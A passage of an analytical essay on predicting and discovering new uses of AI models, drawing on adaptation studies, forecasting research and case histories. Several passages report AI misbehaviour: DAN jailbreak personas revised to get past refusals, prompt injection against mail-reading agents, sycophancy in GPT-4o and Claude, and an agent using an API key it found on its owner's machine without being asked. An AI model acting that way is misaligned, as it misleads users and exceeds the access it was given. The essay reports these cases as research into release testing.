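If she tries one tax question and gets a good answer, the assistant's record is 5 out of 11. After two good answers it is 6 out of 12, and after three, 7 out of 13, or 54%, so she starts to rely on it. This takes three weeks if she tries one tax question a week, or three months if she tries one a month. If she never tries again, she will keep avoiding tax questions even though the model could answer nearly all of them, unless a colleague tells her about it.

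In this example, the speed of adaptation depends mostly on how often people retry something that failed before. A developer can't learn this rate from the candidate model, so it would have to estimate the rate from earlier releases, by following the same people as they returned to tasks they had given up on. The measurements of human adaptation described earlier give only a rough idea of the rate, since they mostly concern wording.

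The simulated users in the τ-bench studies were too cooperative, which is a concern if the developer lets a language model decide when a simulated user retries a task. A simulated user that forgives mistakes and tries everything will probably adopt new uses too early. The developer could check this with a model that is already public, by comparing how many sessions pass before simulated and real users retry a task after a bad answer.

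Updating the simulator with each week's new conversations can keep it current after a release, but the first of those conversations arrive only when people already have the model.

### Predicting how people respond to something new

Social science has better evidence that language models can predict how people respond to situations the models have not read about. Researchers in that field can ask a model to forecast an experiment before the results are public.

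*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and calculated the predicted effects from the differences between versions. Many of the experiments had appeared only after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), used slightly different data. It reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

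A high correlation shows that the model generally predicted larger values for larger effects. The correlation would be just as high if every prediction were doubled, but a forecast of future use would then be seriously wrong. Answering a survey is also a brief response to a text and doesn't involve changing habits.

The strongest evidence is from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which covers a wide range of economic interventions. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments and asked for numerical forecasts of the effects. The models had no web access, and their training data ended before the results came out. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

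Vivalt tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam where students' scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, that would be an error of about half a point. Many real effects are small too, so comparing the model with simple rules is more informative than looking at its error alone. The average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict, and about the right share of results fell within their ranges.

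These are forecasts of averages, which are easier to predict than one shopper's next click. A developer forecasting the share of tax questions also needs an average, so Vivalt's results are more relevant here than the 11.86% in the shopping study. But a few papers accounted for much of the error, and a new model might well be one of the unusual cases. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a framework that was right about 78% of 276 field experiments but had trouble with those on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 276 experiments came from well-known economics literature, so the models' training data may also have included some of them.

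In all of this work, someone had already decided what to measure. Each of Vivalt's questions specifies the intervention, the people and the outcome. A developer could ask how much the share of tax questions will rise if the assistant's accuracy goes from 40% to 90%, and might get a useful answer. But it can't ask how many people will hand over their accounts to the assistant until it has thought of that use, perhaps with the help of a language model that lists possibilities.

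Asking a direct question of this kind takes much less compute than simulating thousands of conversations, so the before-and-after test should include the answer as a competing forecast. If it predicts the new shares as well as the simulation does, the developer can use direct questions to estimate what people will ask, and use simulated users only to find out how the candidate model behaves in response.

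## Judging whether past records could have revealed a new use

A developer can't ask a simulator about a use that nobody has thought of. Reviewing past uses that surprised developers gives some idea of how often nobody had thought of them. The same questions apply to each case. What did the developer expect, and what did people do? Which capability or product change made the use possible? Did earlier conversations contain a small version of it, and had anyone warned of it?

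The answers place a use in one of three groups. A use is absent from the records if no stored conversation contains it, usually because the product could not yet do it. It is present but rare if some conversations contain it but nobody at the company had identified them. It is known but not tested if staff knew people were doing it, or soon would, but no test before the release measured how the model handled it. Searching the records more carefully helps only with uses that are present but rare.

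Hindsight makes this judgment look easier than it is. A million conversations will contain an early example of almost any use that later became well known, along with thousands of unusual uses that never caught on. An early example is good evidence that the records could have revealed the new use only if someone at the time had a reason to single it out.

### What OpenAI feared from GPT-3

When OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it was especially worried about influence operations, in which someone covertly spreads misleading political content. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that OpenAI first designed its rules and misuse detection around risks like this one, and around the risk that people would write malware with its programming model. It later stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes,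 including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse. It had anticipated the rest, but had not expected it "to be so prevalent".

OpenAI had anticipated spam. DevPath's *Navigating Risks* quotes the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, which lists spam and phishing alongside misinformation. Email users had also been receiving advertisements for dubious medicine for years. OpenAI didn't need old conversations to think of this use, but it lacked an estimate of m, the share of traffic it would make up.

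The racist roleplay is harder to judge. OpenAI had no earlier commercial product whose records it could search. But since 2019, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that first ran on the older GPT-2, had been able to take a story in any direction they liked. A search of their stories would probably have turned up something similar.

Fear of influence operations also led OpenAI to limit how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people in past campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study later found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies, and the company came to think that short messages promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

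This comparison of feared and actual misuse is biased because OpenAI could only count the misuse it caught. Spammers are easier to spot than people who run influence operations, who try hard to stay hidden. The feared use did eventually appear, and in May 2024 OpenAI reported disrupting five covert influence campaigns that used its models.

### Emotional support and personal advice

OpenAI said that people had asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice less often a year before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and that such advice had not been a primary focus. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects like suicide and health.

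But OpenAI did know about the problem. It says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and that researchers were already studying emotional reliance, though that work had not become part of the release process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the company had described early testers who seemed to be forming bonds with the model, including one who told it, "This is our last day together."

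The warnings from outside OpenAI were much older. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

It is less clear how quickly this use grew. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million messages from personal accounts and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. That figure covers the whole period from May 2024 to June 2025, so it doesn't show whether the share rose. Over roughly the same period, total traffic grew from 451 million to 2,627 million messages a day. Even if the share had stayed the same, OpenAI would have seen almost six times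 as many of these messages a day.

In either case, the 2024 records contained many messages about personal problems. Even if only one message in a thousand was about a personal problem in June 2024, that would be about 450,000 a day, and a replay of a million random conversations would include around a thousand. OpenAI could have used a grader that looked for sycophancy to compare the updated model's replies with the old model's. This comparison could have missed part of the problem, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and a replay without those memories would not reproduce the effect.

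The April failure is therefore weak evidence that replay fails when new uses appear. The use in question, personal advice, was already in the records, and the company knew about it but had not tested it.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year, mainly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for. In Copilot, most of the change had come from new users. The ChatGPT comparison follows groups of people who signed up in the same quarter, so it may partly reflect which users left. Some work may also have moved to other products. Requests for technical help fell from 12% to around 5% of messages, perhaps because programmers were switching to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), work-related messaging kept declining until December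 2025.

People who had signed up earlier also sent more messages over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". The second explanation is encouraging for replay because a use that people discover slowly, without needing a new model, will probably be in the records before the next release.

### Why surveys and conversation counts disagree

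Estimates of how common it is to use AI for emotional support or personal advice range from about 2% to about a third. Some researchers count messages or conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) is based on about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is based on a later sample of a million. Other researchers ask people how they use AI. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports on a study of adults who use generative AI, and HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24.

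| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations asking what to do in one's personal life | About 6% |
| HealthDay | Young Americans who used a chatbot for mental health support in the past month | 27% |
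| Gawel | Adult users of generative AI who had used it for help with mental health | Nearly a third |

A small share of messages can come from a large share of people. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 110 per person per month. If 1.9% of those messages were about relationships and personal reflection, people sent an average of about two such messages a month. If 27% of people sent all of them, each person in that group sent about eight, enough for one or two short conversations a month. This calculation combines a survey of young Americans with worldwide data from a year earlier, so it shows only that the two kinds of figure are compatible.

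The researchers also define the categories differently. OpenAI's classifier has a separate label for health and self-care, which might include a question about coping with panic attacks. A person answering a survey would probably count that as mental health support. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, people under 18, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. If people are more likely to delete a conversation about a divorce than one about a recipe, the 1.9% is too low. Survey respondents, in turn, may misremember what they did or interpret "support" differently.

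A third method is to collect what people write online about their use of AI. A 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. He gathered his examples from sites such as Reddit and Quora, and Chatterji and colleagues think this made them unrepresentative. People are presumably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them cope with a death than about one that corrected their punctuation.

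Anthropic's two figures do not show that this use doubled in a year. The 2026 definition included questions about careers, money and health, such as whether to take a job, while the 2025 definition required an emotional or psychological motive. The 2026 study also filtered its sample for unique users, which gives less weight to people who use Claude for programming all day. Only 12% of the conversations it classed as guidance, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, were mainly about relationships.

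A developer can forecast failures per 100,000 replies from the share of messages that involve a use, but it needs the share of people who engage in that use to estimate how many a bad update could affect. For example, a fault that appears only in emotional conversations might affect 2% of replies but reach a quarter of users within a month.

Even a good count can miss how a use begins. Anthropic found that longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. A developer that classifies conversations by their first message would record these as coaching or counselling. The 2025 study also did not follow individual users, so it could not identify someone who first asked for help with cover letters and now talks to Claude every night.

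By 2026, Anthropic was measuring sycophancy in personal advice. An automatic grader found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not. A developer that tested for sycophancy with simulated users as polite as those in the τ-bench studies could therefore underestimate how often it occurs.

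The company then gave newer models parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The researchers chose these conversations because they contained sycophancy, so the results do not predict how often the new model would be sycophantic in ordinary use.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

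OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests. The company reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI's records from before August 2025 must have contained many affectionate conversations with GPT-4o, but they could not show how people would react to losing it. The closest precedent was in February 2023, when another company removed erotic roleplay from its companion app, Replika, and some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight. OpenAI could have learned from this, although people had chosen Replika for companionship and most ChatGPT users had presumably come for other reasons.

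A replay could not have measured how users would react, because it only produces replies to grade. GPT-5 could have improved on every measure of honesty and still upset someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth. If the developer has removed the links between conversations and accounts, the developer also can't distinguish one person who talked to GPT-4o on 300 nights from 300 people who each talked to it once.

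Emotional reliance remained difficult to forecast even after OpenAI began to measure it, as the threefold miss for GPT-5.4 suggests.

### Personas that users kept revising

OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT to refuse some requests, but warned when it released the model in November 2022 that it would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Within weeks, people were sharing personas online for the model to adopt, hoping to make it ignore its rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". When OpenAI changed the model and a persona stopped working, users posted revised versions.

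Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts meant to get round models' rules, shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 28 accounts that had kept improving such prompts for more than 100 days. Most people who used a persona could copy one from these accounts instead of inventing it.

Older records showed part of this practice. GPT-3 users had already acted out racist fantasies, so OpenAI knew that people used roleplay to produce content it did not allow. But those records could not include personas written to overcome ChatGPT's refusals, because ChatGPT had not yet refused anything.

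Jailbreak personas differ from personal advice because users respond directly to the developer's countermeasures. Suppose OpenAI trains a candidate model to resist every persona in its records and then replays those records. The candidate will do very well. After the release, people will revise their personas until one works, and thousands of others may copy it within a day. The replay would have measured only how well the model resisted the earlier versions.

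People trying to break the rules and developers trying to stop them adapt to each other, which makes old traffic an unreliable guide even if the number of people trying stays the same. A developer can make its test harder by having a simulated user revise a persona after each refusal, but the simulated user may miss approaches that a few persistent people will find.

### Coding agents for other work

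In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In January 2026 it launched Cowork, a version for people who don't program. According to the Cowork announcement, Anthropic had expected developers to use Claude Code for programming, but they soon began using it for almost everything else as well, so the company built Cowork. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave examples such as planning holidays, making slides, and recovering wedding photos from a hard drive.

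This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it makes the product sound wanted. But Anthropic had said much the same several months earlier, in September 2025, when it removed "Code" from the name of the toolkit behind Claude Code and explained that its own staff were using the software for research, video and notes. So it did not make up the story for Cowork's launch. Anthropic did not report how common these uses were in either announcement, so they could have been 1% of sessions or 30%.

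Claude Code could edit any file and run any command from the start, so it could sort photos as easily as it could fix a program. The label "coding" described the customers Anthropic had in mind. The new uses probably occurred in the first months, though rarely, and Anthropic's own employees created some of them. But a company that labels every Claude Code session as programming would not find these uses.

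### Personal agents built by hobbyists

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who wanted to reach an AI agent on his computer through WhatsApp. He published the code, and other people began running agents on their own machines to handle their email, calendars and messages. In late January 2026 he announced the project's third name, OpenClaw, and said that more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

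Steinberger has told interviewers that early on he sent his agent a voice message out of habit, although he had not built any support for voice, and was surprised when it answered. The agent had identified the file type, converted the file, found an OpenAI API key on his computer, and used it to have the message transcribed.

Hobbyists had tried something similar in the spring of 2023 with Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 work towards a goal through many steps, searching the web and saving files along the way. It often got stuck or repeated the same steps, and many people gave up on it. The number of people who tried such agents would have been a better guide to demand than the amount of continued use, from which a developer might have concluded that there was little demand. Like Ilse with her tax questions, many people wanted to hand over the work and were waiting for a model that could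 do it. Abandoned attempts may therefore be some of the most useful evidence in old records.

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison also warned specifically about agents that have a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and trick it into leaking the data. People who gave OpenClaw access to their mailboxes often combined all three.

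Records of ordinary chats would have contained little of this. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which cover messages up to September 2026, leave out Codex and business accounts, so they probably underrepresent technical use. A hobbyist's agent does send requests to the developer's model, but each request may contain only a small part of the job, and the mailbox, the calendar and the instructions that connect them are on the hobbyist's computer. In this case, a developer could probably have learned more from public code than from its own logs.

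### How the cases sort

The table places each use according to what the developer could have known shortly before it became widespread.

| Use | What made it possible | Earliest small version | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spam with GPT-3 | Cheap, fluent text | Ordinary email spam | Known but not tested |
| Racist roleplay with GPT-3 | Open-ended text generation | Probably text games using GPT-2 | Absent from OpenAI's records |
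| Personal advice from ChatGPT | Better conversation, later with memory | ELIZA in 1966, and ChatGPT's own records | Known but not tested |
| Protest over losing GPT-4o | The model's withdrawal | Replika in 2023 | Absent from OpenAI's records |
| Personas against ChatGPT's rules | Refusals, and sites for sharing prompts | Roleplay with GPT-3 | General risk known, specific versions absent |
| Other work for coding agents | Access to files and commands | Employees' own sessions | Present but rare |
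| Personal agents | More reliable agents connected to chat apps | Auto-GPT in 2023 | Largely absent from chat records, present in public |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, OpenAI had at least considered spam before it released GPT-3, but I know of no published test of how attractive the model would be to spammers, so the "known" part of that label is better supported than the rest.

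The sorting also depends on whose records count. Five of the seven uses had an earlier version outside the developer's product, in other software or in email. A developer that searches only its own conversations will classify a use as absent even when it has existed elsewhere for years.

A developer's categories can hide a use as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 capabilities and reports that, within six months of signing up, people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. The count is cumulative, so it includes a task someone tried once and never repeated. A use that fits none of the 53 categories would be left out of the count or counted under the wrong category.

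To reduce the effect of hindsight, a developer could test whether its old records contained a usable signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it extracts 200 rare uses from its 2024 conversations, 10 of which later became common. It gives the list to a language model whose training data ended in 2024 and asks for the 20 uses most likely to grow. A random choice of 20 would include one of the 10 on average, and four or more only about 1% of the time. If the model finds four, somebody could have learned something from the records at the time about which uses would grow.

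### Whether anyone can list uses in advance

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that the uses of a thing are "unprestatable", meaning that nobody can list them all in advance. In *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), Longo, Montévil and Kauffman give the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what someone wants to do, so there is no fixed number of them and no natural order from one to the next. The three conclude that no procedure can list them all.

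They think evolution works the same way, and trace the swim bladder, which keeps some fish at a steady depth, back to the lungs of earlier fish. Someone studying those lungs could have described how they took in air, but would have had no way to list every later function.

The argument is convincing about complete lists of uses, but less so about any particular use. A computer could print every possible sentence of up to fifty words, and those sentences would cover most uses that people can describe. The difficulty is recognising which ones describe things people will actually do. A developer also needs only the few uses that will matter before its next release, and people had described most of the uses in the table, or something close to them, before those uses became common.

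Steinberger's voice message fits Kauffman's argument better. Transcribing speech is an obvious use of AI, but nobody had planned for this agent to do it, let alone with a key it happened to find. The result depended on the files and programs on his computer. Developers can expect more such surprises as agents work on more computers, because each has a different combination of files and programs for an agent to use.

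John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who study how people use computers, make a more modest claim. In their task–artifact cycle, people's tasks determine what designers build, the new tool changes those tasks, and the changed tasks determine what they build next. For example, Anthropic built Claude Code for programming, people used it for other work, and that work led Anthropic to build Cowork. Personas went through the same cycle much faster, because each new refusal prompted another version.

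On this view, a developer can make a useful list of users' goals, but it goes out of date when people start using the product. Carroll and Rosson recommend that designers write scenarios of use, state what they expect each feature to do for people, and revise both as they learn more. The list of goals given to simulated users therefore needs to include the date it was written.

One reply to both arguments is that broad human needs change much less than particular uses. People wanted comfort, company and less paperwork long before computers, and some have always wanted to get around rules. Each use in the table serves one of these needs. A developer that worked through a list of such needs in 2022 would have had good reason to test how its model responded to lonely or distressed people.

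But a need is a poor guide to how much people will use a product to meet it. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations in Anthropic's 2025 count, though someone reasoning from loneliness, or from films about people who fall in love with machines, might have expected companionship to be one of the main uses of a general assistant. People who turned to a friend or a dedicated companion app instead had just as strong a need for companionship.

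The proportions of even very broad uses can change quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance stayed at about 29%. Adding up the sizes of the changes across all categories and dividing by two, as in the before-and-after test for simulators, gives a shift of roughly 19 percentage points in one year, although people presumably needed to write and find information as much as before.

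Product changes caused some of the shifts in use. Making and analysing pictures and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% of messages, with a large spike in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. The spike faded, but the share stayed higher than before. After another image model was released in April 2026, the share reached 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A developer who had measured this use only during the spike would have overestimated its later share.

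Needs are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how common each use will be. They can help a developer choose situations in which to measure the error formula's ν, the failure rate in a new use, but they can't supply m. The test also has to examine how the model meets the need. If a test had checked only whether Steinberger's agent answered his voice message correctly, the agent would have passed even though it had used his key without asking.

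## Looking for new uses before and during a limited release

No developer can list every use of a candidate model, but it can search for the ones most likely to matter. Part of that search requires only the model and a few hundred dollars of computing, while the rest requires real users, who may do things nobody at the company has thought of.

### Comparing the candidate model with its predecessor

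The simplest procedure is to list what the candidate model can do that its predecessor could not. The list should include new affordances, such as access to a mailbox, and tasks at which the old model usually failed and the new one usually succeeds. It should also include lower prices and the ability to do longer jobs. For each item, the developer asks who has been waiting for it. Abandoned attempts in the old records help to answer this.

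A few people can do this in a week, and it would have put bookkeeping on the list for Ilse's assistant. It works less well when a use depends on several features at once. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep working while the user is away, each with its own cloud computer and browser. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Somebody could read through a list of 4,000 apps, but not the list of about 8 million pairs they form. The comparison also misses new uses of old abilities, such as when programmers started planning holidays with Claude Code.

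### Generated lists of uses and harms

Language models can list many more uses than a product team can. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition. For each use, the model had to give the domain, purpose and capability involved, as well as who would run the system and whom it would affect. In one example, a school takes attendance by matching students' faces against a database. GPT-4 also classified the uses as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the researchers dropped the unlikely ones.

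Herdel and colleagues expected GPT-4 to produce mostly well-known uses if given no guidance, so they gave it 46 domains to work through. Forty came from the European Union's AI Act and its amendments, and six from a discussion among eight members of their research group. People therefore still had to choose the domains for which the model generated uses.

The generated uses covered 96% of those in a review of the research literature. About 12% of the generated uses, including identifying illegal loggers and checking the identities of asylum seekers, did not appear in an automated search of 3 million abstracts. The 25 participating practitioners knew few of the uses but thought people were fairly likely to adopt them.

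The 96% shows only that a model can recall and organise known uses, because researchers had been writing about facial recognition for decades and GPT-4 had probably been trained on much of their work. The 12% is more relevant to a developer looking for new uses, but the study did not track whether anyone took those up.

*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports a similar check of 138 generated uses, of which 91 already existed, 39 were upcoming and 8 were unlikely. The experts and the researchers agreed with the model's classification 91% of the time. They disagreed about 12 uses, in areas such as farming and climate protection, that the model classified as existing and the experts considered unlikely. Such mistakes waste some testing time, but they are less serious than leaving a real use off the list.

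Omissions are harder to notice. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, compared harms generated by language models with harms reported in the news between 2020 and 2023. They took 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and asked two models for one harm per description. The models were GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that they had trained further on about 32,000 harms from the news. The table shows the share of harms in each of six of their ten categories.

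| Category of harm | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B, trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| Economy, such as lost jobs | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Governance of AI | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

The researchers rated 511 of GPT-4's 514 harms as very plausible, so someone reading the list item by item would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet the list omitted two of the ten categories and almost omitted a third. Mistral-7B covered all ten, but about 9% of its answers were not harms. GPT-4 might have filled the gaps if the researchers had asked for twenty harms per technology instead of one, and a current model might do better. The news is also an imperfect standard because it reflects what journalists find worth reporting.

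Some tools link these lists to past events. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one called Farsight, which uses a developer's instructions for an AI application to find reports of similar incidents. The developer can then explore and edit a generated set of uses, affected people and harms. The reports make the harms more concrete, but they also draw the developer's attention toward past incidents.

A list of harms is difficult to score. *LITMUS* (2026) points out that no observation could settle whether a risk is "relevant" to a use, and proposes linking each claim of relevance to documents that support or contradict it. A list of uses can be tested more strictly, because the developer can date the list, wait a year, and count how many of the uses that became common were on it. None of the studies above ran this test.

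Even then, the count depends on which events the developer collects. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of security weaknesses in language-model applications with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the ranking. These incidents, such as discriminatory hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition, involved no weakness in a language model. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how they collected the incidents rather than to the experts' ranking.

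Two lists of uses made independently can be used to estimate roughly how many uses both missed. Suppose a language model lists 60 uses, a group of bookkeepers lists 50, and 30 uses appear on both lists. The bookkeepers found half of the model's uses, so they may have found about half of all uses, which would put the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing. If both lists came from language models trained on similar text, they would probably overlap more and share many omissions, and the estimate of what is missing would be too low.

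### Letting one model explore another

A model can also test the candidate instead of speculating about it. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model acts as a scientist and another as its subject. In each round, the scientist sees some of the tasks it has already tried and proposes a new kind of task, written as a small program with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty, then discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise the subject attempts the task several times, and the software records an ability if the subject consistently succeeds or a weakness if it consistently fails.

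With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups. About one proposal in five was still new at the end, so the search was far from complete. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in the right order. Each task cost about $0.10, so a full run costs a few hundred dollars at most.

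Lu and colleagues then gave the same 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. A developer could compare a candidate model with its predecessor in the same way, and add the tasks that only the candidate solves to the list of new abilities.

The automatic scoring agreed with people fairly well overall, with an F1 score of 0.86, but it was less reliable on tasks that people considered very difficult. It also tended to credit the subject with successes it had not achieved. These weaknesses matter because a stronger model's new abilities are likely to be among the very difficult tasks.

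The method finds abilities, but people may have no use for them. Few people need help with a 17-clue puzzle at work, for example. To identify uses, somebody has to ask who would want the ability, what they would combine it with and what they do now instead. The tasks are also short text exercises, so they would not show what happens when the model has access to Ilse's mailbox for a month.

### Recruiting lead users

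Another approach is to find people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who would benefit greatly from a solution. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, named them lead users in 1986. Many build their own solution instead of waiting for a manufacturer. In a later study at the manufacturer 3M, von Hippel and his colleagues found that the company's own sales forecasts were more than eight times as high for projects based on lead users' ideas as for its other projects.

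Peter Steinberger, who connected an agent to WhatsApp before any company sold him one, fits the description well. To find others like him, a developer could search public code for projects that connect models to email, then ask the person who wrote each one whether they know someone with a more demanding problem. The developer would give perhaps a dozen of these people the candidate model with its new tools and ask them to use it on their own work. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that someone leaks the unreleased model.

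Lead users can often fix mistakes that would stop Ilse, so they may show that a use is possible without showing how often it goes wrong for other people. They are also ahead only in a particular market. A programmer who lets the model manage his inbox may foreshadow what Ilse will do, but he is a poor guide to what lonely people will tell the model at night. People planning fraud will not volunteer as testers, and a dozen testers are too few to estimate what share of traffic a use will make up.

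### Who takes part in a limited release

In a limited release, a restricted group of real users gets the model before everyone else. What the developer can learn depends on whom it admits, for how long, and with which tools.

After the sycophancy failure of April 2025, OpenAI said it planned "in some cases" to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for interested users to try a model and give direct feedback before launch. It also committed to letting qualitative warnings block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Both measures could help find new uses, since testers can describe things that no existing metric measures.

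It is unclear what became of the alpha phase. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* describes a list of "Alpha models" that appeared in ChatGPT, apparently by accident, and soon disappeared. The list is weak evidence that OpenAI was testing something under that name, and no evidence that volunteers had signed up. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Outside evaluators may find faults that staff have missed, but they do not replace users who bring their own problems to the model.

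Some limited releases have other purposes. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the US administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, which relies on a report in The Information, adds that the government was to approve customers one by one. OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Customers chosen for security reasons may all use a model in much the same way. A two-week preview could also easily miss the day Ilse does her accounts, because it includes the last day of a month slightly less than half the time.

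OpenAI limited both who could use Dots and what Dots could do without being asked. It first released them to Pro and Business Premium subscribers in certain markets and to enterprise customers whose administrators switched the feature on. It gave no date for the cheaper and free plans. When a Dot looks for useful work nobody has requested, it can read connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything in them. One early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

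These restrictions protect people, but they also affect what the developer can measure. An agent that can't send a message without approval will not email forty customers by mistake, so its failure rate during the test is a poor estimate of the rate after the restriction ends. The developer can still learn about demand by recording which actions users approve, which they refuse, and which the software blocks. If people approve every invoice within two seconds, many would probably let the agent send invoices by itself.

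### Uses that selected testers are likely to miss

Some uses need a large community to develop, as did the personas people used to get around ChatGPT's rules. The users in an A/B test may be a fair sample of the public, but most of their friends and colleagues still have the old model, so someone who discovers a trick has few people to share it with. A developer can reduce this problem by admitting whole groups, such as everyone in Ilse's workshop or all members of an online forum.

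Other uses take weeks or months of learning, as when Ilse gradually comes to trust the assistant with her taxes. Extending the test helps to find these uses, but it delays the release, and developers rarely want to wait months. As a compromise, a developer can keep the early testers as a separate group after the general release. They will always have had more practice than other users, so new uses may appear among them first.

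Outside businesses also create new uses. A company that builds a bookkeeping service on the model needs time to write the software and find customers, and may not start until the model is guaranteed to remain available. Some businesses also have reasons to avoid a test with named participants. Anthropic has found people reselling access to Claude without permission and networks of automated accounts producing text for search-engine spam, and neither group would have applied for early access.

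### Grouping conversations by purpose

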